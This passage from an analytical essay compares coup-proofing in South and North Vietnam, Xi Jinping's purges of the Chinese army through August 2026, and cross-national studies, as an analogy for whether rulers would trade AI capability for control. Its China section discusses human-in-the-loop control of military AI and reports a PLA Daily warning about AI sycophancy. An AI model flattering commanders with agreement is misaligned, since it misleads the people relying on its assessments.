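Under American pressure, Thieu created a system of battlefield promotions in 1966, but fewer than 2 percent of the officers promoted in 1968 earned their new rank in combat. A candidate for colonel needed three citations, one of them at army level. In 1967 American advisers considered the commanders of three divisions "flatly incompetent", and the ruling generals agreed, but all three kept their jobs because the regime needed their political support. Two of them lost their divisions in 1969 and received training commands.

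The Americans unintentionally made matters worse. Saigon's officers knew that the United States had tacitly supported the coup against Diem. Later leaders therefore distrusted anyone close to the Americans, and those men were often the most capable in the army.

The United States also paid for training. By 1970 the South had 33 training centres and another 25 military schools. Yet in the first half of 1969, 66 percent of its manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and only 4 percent did a month or more. Talmadge presents this as coup prevention in her article, but in her thesis she mainly blames the government's use of the army to run the countryside. Under Diem, officers headed all but five of the provinces. Province chiefs had to manage budgets, trade and local disputes, and commanders did not want to release the troops who kept order. That seems the better explanation for the lack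 of training in battalions stationed far from Saigon. If so, the South's military weakness resulted partly from having so few civilian institutions, and only partly from efforts to keep the army loyal.

Fear of coups explains the command system much better. Diem sent orders to combat regiments from a radio van in the palace garden, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu gave the airborne troops, marines and rangers separate chains of command, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. But in 1960 three airborne battalions and one marine battalion rebelled together, and ordinary army divisions from outside Saigon had to rescue Diem. Both men also reassigned officers so often that a junior officer could expect a new superior every month or two.

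Can Lao informers were so common on military staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own subordinates. The informers tended to report what Diem wanted to hear, and in 1959–1960 he thought he was beating a guerrilla movement that was growing. Thieu later discouraged his commanders from meeting at all, even to discuss the war, because they might also discuss a coup.

### The battle of Ap Bac

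On 2 January 1963 the Southern army tried to trap a guerrilla company that was supposedly guarding a radio station near the hamlet of Bac, about 65 miles southwest of Saigon. The attackers had about 1,200 men, 13 armoured personnel carriers, artillery, helicopters and fighter-bombers on call. They expected about 150 guerrillas but met about 350, who had dug hidden positions along the canals. The guerrillas had rifles, a few machine guns and a mortar with three rounds.

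The plan was to attack from three sides, with infantry from the north, provincial troops called the Civil Guard from the south, and the armoured carriers from the southwest. Colonel Bui Dinh Dam, who was in charge, came from an administrative job and had never led his division in battle. He also had no authority over the Civil Guard or the carriers. Both answered to the province chief, Major Lam Quang Tho, who reported through a different ministry.

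In Talmadge's account of the failed attack, the guerrillas let the first Civil Guard force come within thirty yards, then wounded its commander and killed his deputy. The rest of the men stopped moving. The commander of a second Civil Guard force asked at least three times for permission to attack, and Tho refused each time, apparently because he did not want to lose troops he needed to govern his province. Helicopters landed a reserve company about 300 metres from guns that nobody had spotted, and the guerrillas brought down four helicopters in roughly five minutes.

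The captain of the armoured carriers put off crossing a canal. His vehicles finally attacked a few at a time, and the guerrillas drove them back with gunfire and grenades. Near dusk a battalion of paratroopers jumped in to help, but many landed in front of the guerrillas, and 19 died. Nobody had closed off the east side, so the guerrillas left that way after dark.

Talmadge puts Southern losses at about 63 killed and 109 wounded, and guerrilla losses at about 100 killed. The guerrilla figure is doubtful because an American adviser reported that the troops who entered the village the next morning found no guerrillas or weapons.

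Some of this was bad luck or bad advice. Fog delayed the infantry in the north, the captain of the carriers was knocked unconscious for twenty minutes, and an American adviser had recommended the reserve's landing site. Tho's refusals are harder to excuse. Dam could have ordered him to attack if the army had had a single chain of command. The general reluctance to fight also had a political cause. Diem believed, wrongly according to Talmadge, that casualties in failed offensives had provoked the coup attempt of 1960, so he was wary of operations that might cause more casualties.

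### The division far from Saigon

The 1st Division, which defended the area next to the North Vietnamese border, including the city of Hue, was much better than the rest of the Southern army. In 1966 Thieu gave command of it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled officer with little interest in politics. Truong chose his battalion commanders for their combat records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge examined the division's battles from Hue in 1968 to the final offensives of 1975 and concluded that it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese.

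Talmadge attributes the exception to geography. The division was far from the capital, so Thieu could let it be capable with little risk of a coup, and some fifty thousand enemy fighters had moved into its area. Thieu still wanted a loyal commander. Earlier commanders had sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government, and Truong had led the airborne troops that put the protests down.

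This explains why Thieu could safely allow a good division near the border, but not why he had only one. Talmadge notes that three of the five provinces with the most conventional fighting were outside the 1st Division's area, and one of those three, Kontum, was also far from Saigon. Rulers may miss opportunities to build safe, capable units, or may not have another commander like Truong.

### Political officers and good soldiers

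The Northern army was at least as political as the Southern one. Party leaders insisted on "absolute, direct, and complete" control of it, and even small units had a political officer. Expulsion from the party would end an officer's career. But basic membership was not hard to get, and in some units 90 percent of soldiers counted as members, many through the party's youth groups. The party could therefore insist on loyalty and still have plenty of able men to choose from, unlike a ruler who trusts only his relatives or his sect. Party officials argued for years over whether an officer should be "red" or expert, and the historian Douglas Pike, whom Talmadge cites, thought the experts essentially won.

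Training was mainly military too. By the early 1960s a new soldier had about three months of it, with only about two weeks spent on politics. Before an operation, troops rehearsed on sand tables and then on replicas of the target made from stakes and string, for three days to more than a month. Hanoi put some of its best officers in charge of training, while Saigon used training posts to sideline officers. After battles, units held self-criticism sessions in which soldiers discussed what had gone wrong. Generals could also disagree in public about strategy. In the 1960s Giap favoured a long guerrilla war, the commander in the South wanted to attack more aggressively, and other officers published articles supporting Giap.

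Some of this evidence comes from the North's official history, which the winners wrote. But interviews with captured soldiers and defectors support the main points, including that military training took priority over political lessons.

Political control did cause problems. In 1952 the party was short of trusted officers and had promoted many men for military skill alone, so it required political officers to approve orders down to platoon level. Commanders and political officers struggled over authority into the early 1960s, and there are a few reliable reports of commanders shooting their political officers during battlefield disputes. As the war grew, commanders came to dominate combat decisions, while political officers concentrated on indoctrination, morale and soldiers' personal problems. Hanoi abolished the dual system after the war, which suggests it had been a nuisance. It was still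 far less damaging than a command system designed to stop units from working together.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that armies become professional when politicians leave them alone. Talmadge thinks this confuses the amount of political control with its purpose. Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both kept close personal control of armies that fought well. Under the junta, Argentina's military ran the country, so no civilian leaders could interfere with it, but it was still ineffective. North Vietnam's leaders interfered constantly, but mostly to make their army better at fighting.

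### Nationalism, experience and American protection

The North's most obvious other advantage was nationalism. Ho had spent decades fighting for independence, whereas much of Saigon's elite had worked with the French or the Japanese or had stayed out of the struggle. Nationalism probably made Northern soldiers more willing to fight, but it is less clear how it would have made them better at coordinating an attack, and the South's 1st Division fought well without it. Southerners were also not eager to join Hanoi, and they did not rise up to support its offensives in 1968, 1972 or 1975. Talmadge suggests that nationalism helped mostly by making the Northern regime secure, so that it did not need to weaken its army.

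The North's greater combat experience is a more serious problem for the comparison. The North formed its first six divisions from units that had already fought the French, while Diem's new divisions existed largely on paper. Talmadge replies that Hanoi's success was not inevitable, since its leaders were badly divided in the late 1950s and Diem came close to destroying their network in the South. That is true, but the war against France gave the North both experienced officers and a party that trusted them, and a comparison of only two countries cannot show how much each contributed. The 1st Division is better evidence, because it had the same national history as the rest of the Southern army.

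The South failed despite extensive foreign help. Its armed forces grew from about 150,000 men in the early 1960s to over a million by the early 1970s, with American weapons, money and advisers. American protection may have been harmful. When the Southern army did badly, the United States tended to send more of its own troops, and it had 184,000 in the country by the end of 1965. Thieu could therefore keep his unreliable generals and let the Americans handle much of the danger. This makes South Vietnam a weaker test of whether rulers put preventing coups ahead of defending against foreign enemies, since the Americans were holding off the enemy for several years.

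American protection did not create the system, however. Diem was already choosing officers for loyalty in the 1950s, when fewer than 700 American military advisers were in the country. Thieu also did not reform most of the army when the protection ended. The Americans began to withdraw in 1969 and ended their combat role in 1973, which left him about two years before the final offensive. Saddam later rebuilt the Republican Guard in roughly that time. Thieu may have expected the Americans to return, or may have depended too heavily on his generals to replace them. American protection probably let the regime survive with a weak army for longer, but the regime feared coups before it had that protection.

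### Which rulers pay

The rulers who gave up the most fighting power were the ones who feared the men they had armed. Saigon gave up a lot of it to secure its army's loyalty, while Hanoi, which was more autocratic, gave up rather little because its army was already loyal. The same should apply to AI. We can't tell whether a ruler will accept weaker systems just from knowing that he is an autocrat, since he might supervise them closely and still want them to be as capable as possible. To accept weaker ones, he would need to fear the systems themselves. Diem had good reason to fear his officers, who kept trying to overthrow him, but no ruler has yet lost power to an AI.

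## The Chinese army under Xi Jinping

The Chinese Communist Party, like North Vietnam's, built its own army and has never faced a coup attempt by it. If Talmadge is right that single-party regimes fear coups less, the party should be able to tolerate capable generals. Yet Xi Jinping, who has led the party and the army since 2012, removed most of his top commanders in the three years to August 2026, during an open military rivalry with the United States. China also builds advanced AI, so Xi has to decide how far to trust AI systems as well as his generals.

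### How the party controls the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the party, not the state. As Mattingly explains in *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022), the party's Central Military Commission appoints senior officers and decides where troops go, and its chairman must approve these decisions. The chairman has consistently been the most powerful man in China, whatever his other titles. Deng Xiaoping never formally headed the party or the state, but he chaired the commission for most of the 1980s. Since 2017 a full commission has had seven members: the chairman, two vice-chairmen and four others. The state has its own commission with nearly the same members, but the party's commission holds the real power.

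From the regional commands down to individual units, commanders work alongside political commissars, who watch their loyalty and run political training. Party committees connect the army to civilian politics, since a provincial party secretary is generally also first party secretary of the local garrison and meets its generals regularly. Xi made some of his military contacts this way. In 2000, when he was governor of Fujian and the province was promising to halve its workforce, he pledged to spare its defence forces.

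The party also has discipline inspectors, who investigate corruption and disobedience, but they can be ineffective. Mattingly's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* describes how Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, twice asked the army's inspectors to investigate Gu Junshan, a deputy head of logistics who collected gold statues of Mao. The investigation made no progress until Hu called in the civilian inspectors, which no leader had done before. Gu's protector was Xu Caihou, a vice-chairman of the commission, who according to party investigators took bribes for military posts. Xu reportedly had more than a ton of cash, much of it in boxes marked with the names of the officers who had paid him.

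Officers who had served with Xu were over 50 percentage points more likely than the average officer to become full generals, and about 50 points less likely to have combat experience. The party was getting neither loyalty nor skill from these promotions. Xu had been a political commissar, and *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* notes that Xi's later campaign caught as many political officers as officers of other kinds. The loyalty–competence trade-off does not apply to officers like these, because a ruler who replaces them can have a safer and better army.

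Xi responded by taking more control himself. He broke up the four general departments that had run the army and heavily emphasized the "Chairman Responsibility System", which channels authority over the armed forces through him.

### Loyalty and experience in 10,000 appointments

Mattingly's study of promotions is the best available attempt to measure what Chinese leaders want from their generals. He collected data on the careers of 1,231 officers who had reached at least the level of deputy commander or deputy commissar of a military region, covering over 10,000 appointments. His main analysis covers 674 officers from 1978 to 2019.

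He treats an officer as loyal to a top leader if the two had served in the same region while the future leader held a party or defence post there. For competence he asks whether the officer graduated from a college, university or military academy, and whether he has been in combat since 1949. Results in military exercises would be a better test of skill, but outsiders can't see them. He then estimates an equation of this form:

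promotion = a + b₁ × tie + b₂ × training + b₃ × combat + error

Every variable is 0 or 1, so each b is the difference in the chance of promotion between officers with the characteristic and those without it. The table gives these differences in percentage points, first with each characteristic alone and then with all three together, plus controls such as age and service as a commissar.

| Characteristic | Seat on the party's Central Committee, alone | With controls | Full general's post, alone | With controls |
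|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career tie to a top leader | 19 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| College or academy training | 13 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Combat experience | 31 | 24 | 32 | 21 |

About a quarter of the officers got each kind of promotion, so these differences are large. They suggest that Chinese leaders have looked for officers who are both loyal and competent, and have mostly found them.

Mattingly expects the balance to shift with the threats a leader faces. He identifies two periods of high domestic threat: the protests and leadership splits of 1986–1989, and the challenge from the politician Bo Xilai around 2012. In those periods, 39 percent of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21 percent at other times. His main period of foreign threat is the late 1990s, when China and the United States came close to fighting over Taiwan. In that period, 23 percent of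 the generals on the committee had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 percent at other times.

The results on threats are less robust than the results on promotion in general. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main findings from the published version of the study. But when they used other data to define periods of domestic threat, the estimates changed a great deal, and some reversed direction. The foreign-threat estimates kept their direction more often, but their size changed. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questions the quality of their data and argues that judging when a Chinese leader felt threatened requires knowledge of the case. That is reasonable, but it means the finding depends on one scholar's judgement about a handful of years.

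Age may also explain when combat veterans reached the senior ranks. China fought Vietnam in 1979 and skirmished with it through the 1980s, and officers need about twenty years to rise from a junior command to the senior ranks, so the veterans would have reached the top around 2000 even if nobody had worried about Taiwan. *The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion*, an apparently unreviewed replication, raises this explanation and could not rule it out.

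Mattingly presents his findings as a correction to Talmadge, who wrote that China had little reason to adopt coup prevention practices in recent years. Mattingly shows that leaders favour generals they know, particularly when they feel insecure at home. But the two disagree less than it seems, because he measures promotions and not how well the army would fight. A leader who picks a friend from among several trained officers may give up very little fighting ability. Mattingly's data also end in 2019, before Xi began removing generals he had chosen himself.

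### The purges, 2023 to August 2026

The purges began in the Rocket Force, which controls China's ballistic missiles, including its nuclear ones. According to Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, which draws on Reuters, Beijing suddenly replaced the force's commanders in the summer of 2023. By the end of the year the legislature had removed nine senior officers, including former Rocket Force commanders and men who had worked in procurement. Li Shangfu, who had run military procurement before becoming defence minister, disappeared from public view within months of his appointment and lost the post in October. Investigators also brought down another former defence minister.

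In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, for corruption. Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work, lost his party and military posts that month. Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026) reports that eight top generals were expelled that October, while Verkkouutiset's *Kiina jatkaa kenraalipuhdistuksia* reports that nine were dismissed.

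On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Both had fought against Vietnam, and they were the only generals left on the commission who had been in a war. The ministry said it suspected them of "serious violations of discipline and law", its usual phrase in corruption cases. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed both men from the state commission. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two of the seven members active, one of them Xi. The other was Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Beijing had not yet announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu had left the party's commission, though in practice they were gone.

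Counts of purged officers vary by source and start date. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, cites a Pentagon report that lists 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, including 29 senior operational commanders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in February 2026 that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022, as Li (2026) reported in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*. The higher figure includes likely cases, and Beijing has never published a complete list.

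### Corruption, loyalty or readiness

The official explanation is corruption, and that is probably largely true. Hu's army sold promotions. Victor Shih, a political scientist quoted in Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the commission each year. Many of the first men purged had worked with missiles or procurement, where the money was. The campaign also reaches far beyond the army. Party inspectors punished 983,000 people in 2025, nearly 1 percent of the membership, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026).

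But if bribery was that common, it can't by itself explain why Xi went after particular men at particular times. An editorial in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, suggested that Zhang Youxia and Liu had done something worse than take money. It said they had "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the Chairman Responsibility System and endangered the party's rule. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, thinks Xi is removing generals he considers disloyal, then their subordinates, and will continue until Zhang's influence is gone.

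The loyalty explanation also has a problem, because Xi has purged the people who seemed closest to him. Zhang was an old friend whose father had fought beside Xi's father. Zhong Shaojun, who lost his seat in the legislature in August 2026, had been Xi's personal aide and had watched the commission for him. Even Wilder called that a surprise. ORCA's *Xi Jinping's Control Over the PLA* suggests that Xi may never have known his senior officers very well, and may be finding out about them only after he promotes them. His new defence minister and new Rocket Force commanders came under investigation only months after he appointed them in 2023.

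Some rumours claim that Xi himself is losing power. Joel Wuthnow, writing in China Leadership Monitor, calls such stories fanciful and thinks the evidence mostly suggests that Xi is still in charge. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that Zhang leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, but Beijing has not confirmed it.

Xi may also believe that the old leadership was making the army worse. The PLA Daily accused Zhang and Liu of doing "immense damage" to combat capability. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests Xi knew some units were only pretending to be ready. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu had argued with him about the pace of modernisation and told him the army could not learn to run large joint operations on a political timetable. If so, Xi removed them for giving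 him professional advice that a ruler preparing for war needs.

The vacancies are a reason to doubt that readiness came first. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that a single meeting of the Central Committee could refill the commission, yet Xi had left the seats empty. He thinks Xi either accepts the damage in exchange for political reliability or no longer regards the commission as important. A more innocent possibility is that careful vetting takes time when the officials who did the vetting are also under investigation. The three explanations for the purges also overlap, because a general who sells promotions builds a personal following of men chosen for their ability to pay rather than their competence.

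### What the purges have done to the army

China last fought a war in 1979, so nobody can check claims about its readiness against a recent battle. According to the article in War on the Rocks, if war broke out tomorrow, there would be no high command to lead it. Lim reports an estimate that barely a fifth of key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have temporary ones. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects the purges to limit preparations for a major conflict in the short term.

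James Char, a scholar in Singapore, is less worried and expects daily operations to continue, with second-tier officers filling in. China held its largest exercises yet around Taiwan in late 2025, during the purges. This is quite unlike Iraq before 1986. Of Talmadge's four practices, the purges have plainly affected promotions and high command, but training seems to have suffered much less.

The most serious problem may be bad information. Even a good army can be dangerous to its ruler if nobody will tell him what it can't do. Lim cites Rob Pierce, who predicts that frightened officers will script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness. Wuthnow expects the disruption to pass, but worries about the late 2020s, when better qualified commanders will have less standing to tell Xi that a war is a bad idea.

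RAND (2025) argues more broadly that the PLA exists mainly to keep the party in power and only secondarily to fight. Mattis (2015) similarly thinks both Mao and Deng were willing to sacrifice the army's fighting power for political aims at home. Mattingly was more hopeful in his report on factions, where he judged that Xi had on balance made the army more professional by breaking up the networks that men like Xu had built. He wrote before the latest purges, which don't disprove his claim about the networks. But Xi has since removed five of the six officers he appointed to the commission in 2022, which is hard to describe as ordinary professionalization.

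### Who commands when machines can

Chinese military writers repeatedly say that AI must not replace the commander. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 in the same period, so the share giving the commander final authority rose from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim counted keywords and did not read every article closely, but the position is clearly official, since the Central Military Commission publishes the newspaper.

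The writers rarely cite the need for party control to justify the rule. In Lim's count, arguments about operations outnumber arguments about the party by more than 20 to one. The writers usually argue that only a human can bear responsibility for a war. Lim adds that such arguments protect the standing of professional officers, who would have less to do if machines made the decisions. A ruler's fear of AI is therefore only one possible reason for the rule, and perhaps not the main one.

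The articles also raise practical objections. According to the South China Morning Post, one PLA Daily article warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of a system to tell its users what they want to hear. A commander who has already made up his mind might get the system's agreement instead of an honest assessment, a problem Xi has also had with people.

China says much the same thing to foreigners. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in late 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the principle is not peculiar to autocrats. The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reports that a defence ministry spokesman called for human control of military AI in response to news that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted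 access to American companies' systems. China gives up nothing by criticising a rival's weapons, so statements like this one are weak evidence of what it would give up.

Requiring a human to approve each decision could make a system slower. None of the authors in Lim's examples accepts that loss of speed, though Lim was not looking for one who did. The writers tend to claim that the human makes the whole system better, and some treat close supervision as temporary. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises a PLA Daily article on command systems for autonomous weapons. The article describes "human-in-the-loop", where the machine waits for a person to approve, as an intermediate step towards "human-on-the-loop", where the machine acts and a person can step in. That change would loosen control in return for speed.

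The closest thing to an actual restriction is an "AI commander" that, according to another South China Morning Post report, a team under the engineer Jia Chenxing built and kept confined to a laboratory. The newspaper connects this to the principle that the party commands the gun, because only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the army. It also says that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. If that is accurate, China is restricting AI most where it could take over the leadership's functions. But research prototypes usually stay in laboratories. To conclude that China gave up capability for control here, we would need to know that the army had wanted to use this prototype in the field and decided against it for that reason.

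### What the army is buying

Statements about doctrine are weak evidence of what the army orders. At the party congress in 2022, Xi told the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining the subject. In one article, *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) calls AI an important force for improvement. The Pentagon thinks the PLA is aiming for "algorithmic" warfare by 2030.

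The best evidence on purchases comes from a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. According to Lim, they found the army building AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, tracking submarines and helping commanders make decisions. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The requests are good evidence of what the army wants to buy but weaker evidence of why, since an army with excellent officers might well order the same things. They also do not show that the systems work or that anyone uses them.

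If the three researchers are right about the motive, distrust of generals is pushing Xi towards more capable AI. People who doubt the analogy with coup-proofing would expect this, because Saddam and Diem could only replace a dangerous officer with another officer, whereas machines have no old comrades or followers to promote.

Lim doubts that this will work, because many decision-support systems learn from what officers report. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, which would put false data into a system meant to correct for bad judgement. Systems that work from sensors, such as those that recognise targets or track submarines, are much less affected. The PLA Daily often discusses poor training data, and it mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Lim found no article that connected bad data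 with the purges. Perhaps nobody in the army has noticed the connection, but a writer who had could hardly say so, because Xi's own commission publishes the newspaper. Either way, by controlling his officers, Xi may make the army's AI less useful without having decided to restrict it.

### A rival that is not invading

Xi's purges suggest that strong rivalry does not by itself stop a ruler from damaging his own high command. He wants "significant progress" on modernisation by 2027, and Infobae reports that he means to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. Yet he removed the generals with war experience and left their posts empty for months. Under Mattingly's theory, we would expect more veterans at the top during a foreign threat, but he makes no prediction for a leader who also feels threatened at home.

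The kind of rivalry probably matters. Saddam loosened his control when Iran was trying to overthrow him. The United States is not trying to invade China, and Xi has much influence over whether and when a war over Taiwan begins. Until then, a weak command does him little harm, and he can hope to repair it first. He may also believe he is already repairing it. For the first few years, a ruler who gives up fighting power for safety looks much the same from outside as one who removes corrupt generals so that his army can fight. The officers Xi eventually appoints to the commission should make it easier to tell which he is.

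Xi's intentions for AI are harder to judge. Yuan (2026) describes a Chinese debate about the benefits and risks of bringing AI into nuclear forces. Losing control would be worst there, so a leader would have the strongest reason to accept a weaker system. But decisions about nuclear command are secret. No outside analyst cited here has shown that Xi turned down a useful military AI system because he feared he could not control it, but we would probably not know if he had.

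## The cost of coup-proofing measured across many armies

The armies of Saddam, Thieu and Xi might all be unusual, because scholars of coup-proofing tend to study places where it seems to have done damage. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016), a review of the research, names Saddam's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, whose army did badly against Chad, as often-cited examples. Statistical studies cover many more countries, including any whose coup-proofed armies fought well. They mostly find that coup-proofing makes armies worse, but they disagree about whether it prevents coups.

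### Counting rival forces

It is hard to score a hundred armies on how freely their officers share information. Most statistical work therefore measures counterbalancing, because anyone can look up how many armed forces a country has and how big they are. Researchers take troop figures from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and calculate the "effective number" of ground forces:

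N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one force's share of the country's ground troops. A country with a single army scores 1, and one with two equal forces scores 2. Iraq would have scored about 1.98, not counting the small Republican Guard, when it had 250,000 men in the Popular Army and 200,000 in the regular army.

Because the formula gives most weight to large forces, a ruler with 400,000 regular soldiers and an excellent palace guard of 10,000 scores only 1.05, although the guard may be all he needs to stop a coup. The United States would score about 1.7 if its roughly 450,000 soldiers and 170,000 marines were counted as two forces, although no president created the Marine Corps to protect himself from the army. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster accept in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that a country may divide its forces simply because they do different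 jobs. Sudduth adds that the experts who compile the troop figures define some forces inconsistently. The measure also omits purges, frequent rotation and promotion for loyalty, which did much of the harm in Iraq and South Vietnam.

### What coup-proofed armies lose

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used this kind of data to compare how many attackers died in battle for every defender killed. This ratio is a better test of skill than victory, since a large army can win while losing far more men than its enemy. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each enemy they killed. Pilster and Böhmelt think coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units, though casualty ratios can't show which of these matters most. Casualty figures are also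 often unreliable, as they were at Ap Bac.

Because armies are compared with their opponents, how much coup-proofing hurts a ruler in war depends on the enemy. A ruler who weakens his army may lose little if his main rival is just as afraid of his own generals. Iraq could fight Iran for years with a badly run army partly because Iran had purged its own army.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, tried to measure coup-proofing more directly than earlier researchers, who had often counted recent coups. Neither Iraq nor the United States had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, but the United States had a strong norm against military intervention in politics, while Saddam had removed anyone who might have overthrown him. Narang and Talmadge answered thirteen questions about each country that fought an interstate war over roughly a century, such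 as whether an intelligence service watched the regular army and whether civilian leaders and officers regularly exchanged information. They found that states that coup-proofed were substantially less likely to win, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. States that gave their armies a large role at home were also substantially less likely to win.

*Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, reports that militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Those that did a lot of domestic administration, as South Vietnam's did, lost at nearly three times the rate of those that did not. It also reports that every military that excluded officers in this way lost in under six months. That can hardly be true of all armies that choose officers for loyalty, since Iraq's fought Iran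 for eight years, so the original finding was probably narrower. A result without exceptions also tends to come from a small number of cases.

Neither ideological training nor the presence of paramilitary forces had a significant effect on who won. This raises a problem for studies that measure coup-proofing by counting forces, but it fits Quinlivan's view that parallel units need not ruin an army. Surrounding an army with guards may weaken it less than filling it with loyal but mediocre officers. The evidence isn't strong enough to settle this, because many countries with good armies also have armed police, and researchers who answer questions about an army usually know whether it won, which could bias the answers.

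Coup-proofing may also make civil war more likely. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that African states with more counterweights were more likely to experience civil conflict. He argues that leaders who fear coups accept a higher risk of rebellion, which is usually a less immediate threat to them. Sudduth describes a similar finding by the political scientist Philip Roessler, who studied ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa. Rulers who excluded a rival group from government faced fewer coups from its members but more rebellions, partly because the excluded men could use what they knew about the state to organise against it.

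A ruler's best troops may be able to defeat rebels, but he has to be willing to send them. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, expects coup-proofing to cause civil conflict mainly where the danger of a coup is high, because the ruler then keeps those troops near the capital. *Capital gains* (2026) starts from the idea that government troops fight worse the further they are from the capital, and argues that this effect depends on how much the ruler has counterbalanced. The earlier cases could support opposite predictions about how counterbalancing changes the effect. Syria kept its newest tanks around Damascus, which should have made its forces even weaker far from the capital. But Thieu allowed a good division to develop near the northern border because it was too far from Saigon to threaten him.

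### A coup in the laboratory

Real rulers who coup-proof differ from those who don't in many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory experiment by deciding which leaders face the threat of a coup. In one experiment, participants formed groups, and each group's leader chose a general to fight a war in every round. Some generals were more likely to win, while others belonged to the leader's subgroup and so had more reason to keep the leader in place. In some groups a general could attempt a coup, in others the members elected their leader, and in the rest the leader could not lose office.

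Leaders who faced coups were more likely to choose a loyal general over a more capable one. In a second version of the game, where generals gained strength from experience in command, these leaders were more likely to rotate their generals. Elected leaders chose the best general about 92 percent of the time, excluding one participant who made 6 of the group's 21 poor choices. The threat of removal was apparently enough to make participants give up ability for loyalty, since they were not dictators and had no reason to hate their generals.

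Leaders in the experiment had some pressure to choose well because their groups fought in every round, whereas a real ruler may hope that war never comes. But defeat could not remove a leader from office, and a losing group still received something. We can therefore infer little from the results about rulers such as Saddam in 1986, who might lose power to a foreign army.

### What the ruler gets in return

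The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that parallel forces usually don't deter skilled plotters in the way Quinlivan describes. For *Preventing Coups d'état*, she assembled new data on security forces in many countries and studied sixteen coup attempts in detail. Rulers who counterbalanced their armies with parallel forces did not face fewer attempts, but the attempts they faced were less likely to succeed.

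Counterbalancing could defeat a coup by making it hard for plotters in different forces to coordinate, or by giving some of the forces a reason to fight back. De Bruin found more evidence for the second explanation. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, explains that a new military government might disband the parallel forces or reduce their influence, so their members have something to lose if the ruler falls, whatever they think of him.

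However, De Bruin found that the odds of a coup attempt rose in the year after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but did not change significantly after they created presidential guards or militarised police. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she explains that counterbalancing can provoke soldiers by causing "resentment and anger within the armed forces". Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars.

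Rulers may create new forces because they correctly expect a coup, which would explain the increase in attempts. De Bruin acknowledges she can't rule this out. Her cases also don't all fit the averages. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard, one of the types of force that look harmless in the data, but his army still overthrew him in 1966.

Researchers using other measures get different results. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, an earlier article that Sudduth reviews, Powell found fewer coup attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces were large compared with the regular army, but the effective number of forces had no effect on either. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that attempts were rarest at middling levels of counterbalancing. They also found that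 counterbalancing had no effect on whether coups succeeded, which contradicts De Bruin. De Bruin's measure is probably better for this purpose because it counts only forces outside the military chain of command.

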